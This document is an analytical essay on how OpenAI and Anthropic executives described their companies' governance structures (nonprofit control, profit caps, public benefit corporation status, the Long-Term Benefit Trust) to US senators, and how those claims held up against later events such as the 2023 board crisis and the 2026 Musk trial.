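# AI Companies' Mission Structures as Reassurance to Legislators and Regulators

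## The corporate structures and the officials they were described to

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its commercial arm under the control of a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of outside trustees the power to elect some of its directors. These unusual arrangements are examples of mission structures, which are legal arrangements of ownership or control for holding a company to a stated public purpose. Executives have cited them to legislators and regulators as a reason for trust, most visibly at US Senate hearings in 2023. Such a statement is a structure claim, as is an executive's assurance that he has no financial stake in the company he runs. It is still unclear whether these claims changed anything that officials did.

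In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and oversee management. Only stockholders can remove directors or sue them. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its own design, concludes that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can bargain over a contract, but members of the public harmed by a product they never bought have no contract and no power over the board. Each mission structure tries to fix this by changing a different part of the arrangement.

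### Nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no stockholders. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring, says the charity raised 130.5 million dollars in donations. That was far too little for the computing power its leaders wanted, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and pay its staff in something like shares (OpenAI, 2019).

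The new company was a limited partnership, a form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. Investors thus got no vote on the nonprofit's board, whose sitting members chose new ones. OpenAI also set rules for that board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, for example on payouts. (In March 2019 three of the eight directors worked for the company, and the charitable foundation of a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had invested in it.)

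Under this arrangement, the directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Investors and employees accepted in writing that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

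Humanity cannot go to court, so state attorneys general do so on its behalf. Delaware's attorney general can act because the nonprofit has its legal home there, and California's can because its assets are there. The letter's signatories add that a decision that clearly threatens the charitable purpose is outside the corporation's legal powers, so it does not bind the charity even if directors with no personal interest approved it. The signatories were arguing a case, but attorneys general do enforce a charity's purpose under ordinary charity law.

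### The profit cap

A profit cap is a contractual limit on what an investor or employee can receive, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. For example, if an investor puts in $10 million under a 100-fold cap and the stake turns out to be worth $3 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

TechCrunch used the same example of a 10 million dollar investment when OpenAI announced the cap, and noted that the cap left some people uneasy. Their unease is understandable, because the cap has no effect until the investment has returned 1 billion dollars. Very few investments ever return 100 times the original amount, although OpenAI's founders said they had exactly that case in mind. The cap also does not limit what OpenAI itself can earn.

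OpenAI announced the 100-fold cap only for first-round investors, among them Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. It would negotiate every other cap in advance with the investor concerned, and it expected the multiples to fall as the company progressed. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft, which became a far larger backer, was not in the first round. People often mistake the 100-fold cap for a general rule, and the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* was written largely to correct them. It records a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that by 2021 the cap was in single digits. A remark is weaker evidence than a contract, but if the cap were fivefold, the same 10 million dollars would stop paying out at 50 million, and the nonprofit would start collecting much sooner.

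The cap is a term in a contract, so the nonprofit is the party with a reason to enforce it, and an attorney general can act on the cap only through the nonprofit. The parties can also agree to change the contract. OpenAI said in the 2019 announcement that it might update the details of its structure "as the world changes".

### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit. As in other for-profit companies, stockholders elect the board and investors' returns are not capped. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must weigh: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its certificate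 of incorporation. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view their duty to stockholders obliged them to sell, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own the platform. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could also have considered the public's interest.

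Only the stockholders of a public benefit corporation, who also elect its board, can sue the board. *Not for Private Gain* points out that they have a financial reason to favor returns. The beneficiaries of the public purpose have no legal claim. Anthropic has every reason to speak well of the form, but it concedes most of this, saying that the form gives directors legal latitude without making them accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, so a board that neglects it may be hard to catch.

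Several listed companies have this form, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, though all are far smaller than the AI companies. OpenAI's for-profit arm adopted the same form in the company's October 2025 recapitalisation.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic responded to the weakness of the public benefit corporation by changing who picks the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds Class T stock, which earns nothing but carries the right to elect and remove some of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, it added that trustees make these choices in consultation with the company.

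*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the Trust's power over the board was to grow in stages, from one director in five to three in five. By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops counted four that belonged to the Trust, one of them vacant, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). Common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders elected one.

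The arrangement changed again when Anthropic went public. Anthropic closed its share offering on 20 November 2026, having sold 1.127 billion shares at 83 dollars each (Anthropic, 2026). In its registration statement, Anthropic says that the Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. La Nación gives a more qualified account, in which the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three more. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes among those shareholders. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither install nor remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The Trust's majority therefore depends on a seat over which the founders have something close to a veto.

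The Trust also does not manage the company. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had all its seats. The board can, so the Trust has influence through the directors it elects. Stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental design. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the current terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

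The trustees have a duty to use their votes so that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests with its public purpose. It is less clear who could enforce that duty. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no named beneficiaries who might complain. Its trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops. No attorney general oversees the Trust in the way that Delaware's and California's oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

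### The officials and their powers

Congressional committees write bills, question witnesses and can demand documents. After a hearing, members can also send a witness written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers. A committee cannot impose a rule on a company by itself, because a bill needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. State legislatures work in much the same way and can pass their own AI laws. An AI statute would bind every developer it covers, including those with no mission structure, so one company's unusual board is at best a partial reason for not passing it.

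State attorneys general supervise charities, so a company's nonprofit structure falls under their legal authority. They can investigate a nonprofit's directors, go to court if the directors stray from the charitable purpose, and challenge a deal that would put charitable assets to other uses. *Not for Private Gain* is a letter to two of them, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware. Its signatories warned that OpenAI's proposed restructuring at the time, in which the nonprofit would give up control, would also take away the attorneys general's power to protect the public. If that is right, nonprofit control should reassure an attorney general more than a senator, because the attorney general has a means of enforcing it.

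Competition authorities review mergers, as well as investments that might give one company influence over another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department generally have to persuade a court before they can block a deal, while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission can prohibit a merger themselves. These authorities look at who controls a company, and it isn't their job to judge whether it serves humanity. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told a Judiciary subcommittee that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company. This was background for the senators, but a competition authority reviewing Microsoft's investment would have to decide whether it was true.

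### Claims about structure and promises about conduct

Altman testified that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, which is a claim about OpenAI's structure. He also gave the senators assurances about its conduct, saying that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it tests each new version before release.

Promises about conduct and claims about structure need different checks. If a company promises to test every model and then releases one untested, it has broken its word, and an outsider who learns the dates can show it. A structure claim is about who has the power to decide, and outsiders can verify it from charters and contracts where these are public. But it can be accurate on the day of a hearing and out of date two years later without anyone having lied. The listener must also assume that whoever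 holds the power will use it for the stated purpose even when doing so is expensive. The claim that a chief executive owns no shares requires a similar assumption, because owning none removes one motive for putting profit first but doesn't remove ambition or rivalry.

### Three kinds of influence

An executive who describes his company's structure to officials could change how they treat him. Senators might question him more gently, praise his company, or treat him as an adviser on the rules instead of as someone who stands to gain from them. Hearing transcripts are the natural place to look for this effect, though senators may be friendly more because of the witness's manner, or because he says he welcomes regulation, than because of anything about his board.

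Influence on legislation matters more and is much harder to establish. It would mean that a legislature dropped, delayed or weakened a bill, or added an exemption, at least partly because members believed that a company's structure already restrained the company. Bills fail for many reasons, and most fail regardless of what anyone says, so courtesy at a hearing is poor evidence of an effect on the law.

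Influence on an individual regulatory decision is narrower. For example, an attorney general might agree not to oppose a restructuring, or a competition authority might decide that an investor has not gained control. The official often has to give written reasons, so readers can check whether the company's structure was one of them. Such a decision can depend on a board seat or a voting right even if no legislator ever considered either.

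## What AI executives told legislators about their companies' structures

Executives have made four types of claim to Congress about their companies' structures. These concern who has the final say over the company, how much money investors and employees can take out of it, what the speaker stands to gain, and whether a large backer such as Microsoft can tell the company what to do. Altman made all four for one Senate hearing in May 2023, partly in writing and partly in answer to questions. OpenAI had much less to explain when its executives first came to Congress, because it was then simply a charity.

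### OpenAI as a charity, 2016 and 2018

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 30 November 2016. Route Fifty (2016) reported that the hearing was billed as Congress's first on artificial intelligence. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he introduced OpenAI as "a non-profit AI research company" with a mission to build safe, advanced AI and distribute its benefits to everyone. He returned to the point once, near the end, telling senators that nonprofits such as OpenAI and the Partnership on AI were forming to ensure that research was responsible and beneficial.

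He spoke warmly of the industrial laboratories, which he said published everything they discovered, and did not argue that a nonprofit was safer than a company. He thought most top scientists in the field, including those at Google and Facebook, cared more about advancing society than about personal gain. He asked the government for money for basic research, better pay for academics, public contests and closer monitoring of progress. None of these proposals would have restricted OpenAI, so there was no rule for its nonprofit status to replace.

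Brockman testified again in June 2018, at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*. He again mentioned nonprofit status in one clause and said more about money. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might create as much value as 100 Microsofts, and that in that case "returns beyond some point should not exclusively belong to a small group of people", because the rest of humanity would have borne the risks of developing it.

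OpenAI announced its profit cap nine months later, which put much the same idea into a contract. In 2018, though, Brockman was describing a principle from OpenAI's charter, and the charity had no investors yet whose returns it could limit. His recommendations were again mild: better measurement of AI progress and the foundations of international coordination.

### Altman's written testimony, May 2023

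By 2023 the word "nonprofit" meant something different at OpenAI, because the charity now governed a company with a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Altman appeared on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. In his written testimony, Altman told the senators that OpenAI had an unusual structure that "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission". He listed five provisions:

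1. The principal entity is the nonprofit, a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code.
2. OpenAI's for-profit operations have profit caps and sit under a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controls.
3. Each director has a legal duty to further the nonprofit's mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The subsidiary may make and distribute profits, but the mission comes first, and the nonprofit's main beneficiary is humanity, not investors.
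4. Independent directors make up a majority of the board, and they hold no equity in OpenAI.
5. Binding legal commitments cap the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps everything above the caps for humanity's benefit.

(OpenAI's website gives 22 June 2023 as the submission date, five weeks after the hearing. Altman's answers to the senators' later written questions have the same date.)

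"Ensures" is a strong verb for provisions that give directors the power to put the mission first but can't make them use it.

Altman also mentioned the caps on investors' returns twice without giving a figure, so a reader could not tell whether investors stopped earning at twice their money or at 100 times. He told the subcommittee only that the independent directors had no equity, not who they were or who had chosen them.

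Altman then said that Microsoft had announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. He praised Microsoft's "unique alignment" with OpenAI's values but said that OpenAI was "an entirely independent company governed by the OpenAI Nonprofit". He argued that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was making the same point to the press. GeekWire quoted him disputing Elon Musk's assertion that Microsoft controlled OpenAI and saying that a nonprofit board did.

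A board seat is only one way to influence a company, and Altman's testimony mentions others. He wrote that Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI the capital and supercomputers it needed, and that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model) with no one outside the company except Microsoft. None of this contradicts the statement that Microsoft lacked control, but a company that depends on one partner for money and computing power has reason to keep that partner happy, even if the partner has no board seat.

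Altman's last point about OpenAI's structure was that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". If that holds, it would keep the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever make out of its investors' control. But it depends on someone deciding that a system counts as AGI. OpenAI's definition leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and Altman did not tell the senators who would decide.

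### What he said in the hearing room

Very little of this was said at the hearing itself. In his oral opening, Altman called OpenAI "an unusual company" and explained that its founders had set it up that way because AI was an unusual technology (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said, "We are governed by a nonprofit," and added that a mission and a charter drove the company's activities. The rest of his opening covered the uses of AI, OpenAI's safety tests and the need for government regulation. He did not mention Microsoft there, and he did not mention the profit cap aloud at any point in the hearing.

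Marcus challenged the independence claim a few minutes later. He told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan came down to "trust us", and asked why anyone should. He quoted OpenAI's original mission statement, in which the founders promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft". When Senator Josh Hawley asked about targeted advertising, Marcus added that OpenAI was now working for Microsoft. Altman did not respond to either remark, and no senator asked him to.

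Altman answered senators' concerns about the profit motive by describing OpenAI's business model. Hawley feared that AI systems would intensify the competition for people's attention, and Senator Jon Ossoff warned that companies whose income depends on screen time design their products to maximize it. Altman told both of them that OpenAI did not have an advertising business, and that it was so short of computer chips that it would be glad if people used its products less. A company can change its business model far more easily than its charter, and when Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never."

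Senator John Kennedy raised the subject of Altman's own money. According to the U.S. Senate's official print, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI systems, a set of safety tests that models must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

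Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No," Altman answered. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy found this interesting and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman replied that he did the job because he loved it, and Kennedy ended his questioning.

Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI in reply to a half-joking question, and the passage on OpenAI's structure in his written testimony didn't mention his equity. By then, Kennedy had already asked whether Altman could run the new regulator, and Altman had offered to suggest names. His answer about equity therefore can't explain why Kennedy treated him as an adviser on the rules, and at most it confirmed an impression Kennedy already had.

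Booker was the only senator who asked about the structure directly. He called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and invited him to explain the nonprofit. He added, "you've even capped the VC people", meaning venture capitalists, and said he wanted "folks to understand that". Booker already liked the structure, and he had probably heard Altman explain it in private, since he referred to an earlier meeting between them.

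Altman began with OpenAI's founding. He said that few people had thought AGI possible then, and that the founders had wanted to build it with humanity's interests at heart. Before he reached the profit cap, Booker interrupted, said he hoped more of this would get onto the record, and asked about advertisements. This was the best opportunity anyone gave Altman to explain how OpenAI worked, and he described the founders' intentions but none of the company's rules.

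Booker returned to the subject in a second round of questions. He said he found Altman's story fascinating and his values compelling because he had many concerns about corporate intentions. He asked Marcus about the concentration of corporate power. Marcus conceded that Altman's values had become clear that day, but warned that even with a nonprofit like OpenAI, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". This oversimplified OpenAI's rules, because investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it was the closest anyone came to asking whether the structure would last. Booker did not pursue it, and turned to whether a few rich companies would have too much influence in Washington. Altman agreed this was a worry and said it was a large part of why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI.

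### What the senators left unasked

Nobody asked how large the caps were, how much Microsoft would receive before it reached its cap, who chose the nonprofit's directors, whether the directors could change the structure, or who could sue them if they neglected the mission. Kennedy did not ask whether Altman had an interest in OpenAI through a fund or another company, although the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had introduced Altman as a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

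There are possible innocent explanations for the senators' limited attention to company structure. Each senator had seven minutes, and they cared about subjects including elections, copyright, children's safety and jobs. The hearing was about AI in general, and structure was a detail of one witness's company.

Senators could also submit written questions, without the time limits of the hearing. Kennedy, Thom Tillis, Dick Durbin and Blumenthal did so, asking about tests for dangerous capabilities, copyrighted training data, harm to children and legal liability. None of them asked about the nonprofit, anyone's equity or Microsoft's stake, and Altman (2023) did not raise these subjects himself in *Questions for the Record*.

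When Kennedy asked for a list of the tests a model must pass, Altman answered that a "safety board" gave extra review to models much more capable than earlier ones. He described no part for the nonprofit's directors in the decision to release a model, though the question was a natural opportunity to do so. That may be sensible, since boards of directors rarely approve individual products. Still, a senator who had read both documents would have known that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI, but not of any decision in which its control had made a difference.

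### Anthropic in July 2023

The same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began by calling Anthropic "a public benefit corporation that aims to lead by example" in making AI systems safer and more controllable. He used nearly the same sentence when he spoke. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal had already used the term "public benefit corporation" when introducing him, and neither man explained what it meant.

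Amodei moved straight on to Anthropic's research, then spent his short remarks on the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons. He did not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust when he introduced the company. This is a little surprising, because the Trust supports a much stronger claim about control than the corporate form does. The contents page of the printed record lists no questions for the record, so it shows no written answers in which he might have said more.

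Minutes earlier, Hawley had told the hearing that Google, Microsoft and Meta were sure to do well out of AI, and that many of them had invested in "the companies we're going to talk to today". Being a public benefit corporation does not address that worry, because such a corporation can take money from anyone, including large technology companies.

Brockman, Altman and Amodei had by this point made the following claims.

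| Type of claim | OpenAI, 2016 to 2023 | Anthropic, in Amodei's introduction of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Control | OpenAI is a nonprofit (2016 and 2018); the nonprofit fully controls the for-profit arm and will govern AGI (2023) | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation |
| Limits on returns | Returns beyond some point should not go only to a few people (2018); binding commitments cap profits (2023) | None |
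| Personal motive | Altman has no equity and earns enough for health insurance (2023) | None |
| Independence from investors | Microsoft has no board seat and does not control OpenAI (2023) | None |

Anthropic's entry under "control" fits loosely, because the company's legal form does not change who picks the directors. OpenAI's four claims also depend on one another. Altman's main argument that Microsoft did not run the company was that the nonprofit did, so the independence claim was only as strong as the control claim. The claim that he held no equity was the most memorable of the four and probably the least durable, because it would no longer apply if he left or accepted shares, whereas the nonprofit's control could continue after he left.

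### Whether the companies offered structure in place of law

The 2023 testimony does not fit well with the suspicion that the companies were offering their structures as a substitute for regulation, on the theory that a firm that already answers to humanity does not need a regulator.

Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical", and he proposed licensing and testing for AI models above a capability threshold. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He asked for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" and never suggested that a nonprofit deserved lighter treatment. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". In July, Amodei also urged Congress to pass a law (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The Center for AI Policy's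 *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them.

These requests had limits. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because of what later systems might do as they approached AGI, not because of what the models of 2023 could do. In his written answers he supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and he saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies before new laws took full effect. Asking for a law also carries little risk for a company that expects Congress not to pass one. Hawley complained in July that he had heard a lot of talk in the Senate about Big Tech and seen "absolutely zero movement" on meaningful legislation. The requests therefore don't prove that either company wanted strict rules soon, but they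 do show that neither chief executive was telling Congress to rely on his company's structure instead of legislating.

Perhaps the structure helped indirectly, by making the request for regulation more believable. When a leading company asks the government to require licenses, people wonder whether it wants to keep out competitors. Marcus warned at the May hearing of rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. An executive who owns no shares, and whose investors have capped returns, can answer that suspicion better than most.

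The transcript offers only weak support for the plausible idea that Sam Altman used OpenAI's structure to reassure legislators. Senator Lindsey Graham asked him why he was so willing to have a regulatory agency. This was an obvious time to mention OpenAI's nonprofit or his lack of equity, but Altman talked about the technology's benefits and dangers instead.

The senators' goodwill seems to have come at least as much from meeting Altman as from anything in OpenAI's charter. Blumenthal said that he had talked with Altman privately and agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks. Even Marcus said that Altman's sincerity was more obvious in person than on television. At the end, Blumenthal said the witnesses showed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to participate, in contrast to industries that claim to favor rules and then object to every one. He praised their attitude to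 regulation without mentioning how any of their companies were organized.

Booker's remarks are the best evidence that these structures influenced legislators, because he explicitly tied his admiration for Altman to the nonprofit and the profit cap. In his closing remarks, though, he said that most industries resist even reasonable regulation. He acknowledged that there were "noble companies out there" but still thought that only enforceable rules would make the technology serve democratic values. In July, Blumenthal took a similar view of the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House. He welcomed them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

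### Altman's return in May 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee, when OpenAI was planning to restructure. One of his questioners was Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, whose attorney general oversees the nonprofit. *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), published by her office, reports that she asked about OpenAI's organizational changes, its commitment to using AI responsibly and whether it would honor the statements in its charter. Her questions concerned changes to an arrangement that Booker had treated as admirable when he asked Altman to explain it. She complained that five minutes would not be enough and promised to send written questions.

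Altman answered that he hoped the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in the world (Fortune, 2025). He said the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission, which "would make it possible for us to raise the capital needed" to supply OpenAI's products, while the company would "still stick to our mission".

In 2023 Altman had also written that OpenAI's structure helped it secure the money it needed, but he had described the nonprofit as the body that controlled the company and kept everything above the caps. In the remarks that Fortune quoted, he mainly promoted how much money the nonprofit would have. That money could do a lot of good, but it would not restrain the company, and Altman did not say who would control the new corporation or what would happen to the caps.

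Altman's message about regulation had also changed by 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift since 2023, with Altman and the other executives now urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Fortune noted that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and that such references were conspicuously absent in 2025. Senators were hearing about a public mission from a company that also wanted less regulation, which came closer to offering structure in place of regulation than anything Altman or Amodei said in 2023. Even so, in the remarks quoted, Altman argued that OpenAI needed the new structure to raise money, and he did not present it as a reason for Congress to hold back.

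## How the statements compare with the later record

Most of what Altman told the Senate about OpenAI's structure in May 2023 was accurate at the time. Two and a half years later, the profit caps were gone, along with the nonprofit's claim on all returns above them, though the nonprofit still formally controlled the company. His most disputed remark, about his own finances, was incomplete when he made it.

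### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy came up again three years later in a federal court in Oakland. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its biggest early donor, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 Altman confirmed on the witness stand that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run. He was a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund that owned a stake in OpenAI.

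Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had not disclosed this interest to the Senate. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," Altman replied, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, adding that people understand what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether he had taken Kennedy for a very sophisticated investor. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination. That complaint doesn't help Altman on this point, because he had admitted the interest.

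OpenAI disclosed the interest in 2023 on a page about its structure, dated 28 June. The page stated that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he joined OpenAI full-time. It was dated six weeks after the hearing and six days after Altman's written answers to the senators, which could easily have included the same information.

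Whether Altman's Senate answer was false or only incomplete depends on what "equity" covers. The answer was true if the word means shares held in his own name, since he had none, but wrong if it includes any stake that rises and falls with the company's value. Press accounts have split on the same point, with AIChief calling the statement technically accurate and Tech Brew writing that Altman had denied holding a stake that he now appears to have had.

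The leading American perjury case on answers of this kind is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even when the witness means to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for pressing for the rest. Kennedy joked about lawyers and did not press further.

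A legislator has different concerns from a criminal court, though. Altman's answer mattered to Kennedy because it suggested he had nothing to gain from OpenAI's success, and a small indirect interest weakens that suggestion a little. Altman had also volunteered that he had no equity, since Kennedy had asked only whether he made a lot of money. His "No" to that question was fair, as his salary was modest for the head of such a company (about $76,000 in 2023, according to the nonprofit's tax return).

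It was less fair as a description of his finances. Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* put their value at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company with no revenue yet. Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, and he testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with it. He had therefore already proposed a deal between OpenAI and a company he partly owned when he appeared before Kennedy. In his defense, Altman says that he recused himself on both sides when the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, and that the board knew about his conflicts. Recusal is a standard remedy, and it may well have been enough. But these stakes probably gave him a much larger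 financial reason to care about OpenAI's decisions than the Y Combinator fund did, and his statement that he had "no equity in OpenAI" did not disclose them to senators.

Altman told The Information that summer that his approach to conflicts of interest was to avoid direct ones and "disclose everything" (Fortune, 2023). Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, alleged in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while saying he had no financial interest in the company (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said his ownership was only a temporary legal arrangement and that he did not profit from the fund. He had given up control of it by the time Toner spoke.

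The claim also covered only Altman. In the same trial Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI of nearly $30 billion, according to a Reuters headline that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter asking Altman about conflicts of interest. This was consistent with what Altman said in 2023, since he had told the senators that employees could profit up to a cap. But a senator who remembered only that Altman held no shares would have had little idea how much OpenAI's leaders stood to make.

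On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a unanimous jury found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury's role was advisory and that it never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. Fortune (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure. They had even less reason to rule on the Senate testimony, which Molo had used only to attack Altman's credibility. The finding on timeliness depends on what Musk knew and when, so nobody can fairly cite the verdict as clearing or condemning Altman's answer.

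### Control by an independent board

Altman had written that independent directors made up a majority of the nonprofit's board, which was correct in May 2023. The board had seven members, of whom Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other four were Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the former congressman Will Hurd and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

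Hurd left that summer to run for president, and nobody replaced him. Within months of the hearing, the board was therefore split evenly between three employees and three outsiders, and the claim of an independent majority no longer held unless one counted Altman as independent because he held no equity.

In June 2023 Altman made a stronger claim in public, telling a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with this technology. He said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

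The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to do this. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's trial testimony that there was no single cause. She described a pattern of behavior that concerned Altman's honesty and candor and "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejects these descriptions and told the court that the episode resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown of trust.

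Within days Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Besides their loyalty, many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed too. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

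Altman returned after five days. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports from the courtroom that one of his conditions was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. Taylor testified in 2026 that he had found nothing that warranted the dismissal. He also said the decision to rehire Altman was based on the understanding that OpenAI would be finished as a business without him, since most of the staff meant to leave.

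These five days are the best available test of the control claim, and they support part of it. The directors removed the chief executive without asking investors and gave Microsoft almost no warning, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. An ordinary board would have been very unlikely to do this. Altman's written testimony was therefore right that the nonprofit, not the investors, had legal control.

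But the testimony had used the word "ensures", which the later record contradicts. The directors had the votes to fire Altman but could not enforce their decision, because the staff could leave and a rich partner was ready to hire them. Altman conceded on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that the board's legal ability to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice. None of the five provisions he had listed for the senators addressed this problem. They limited what employees could earn, on the assumption that the limit would keep employees' interests from mattering too much.

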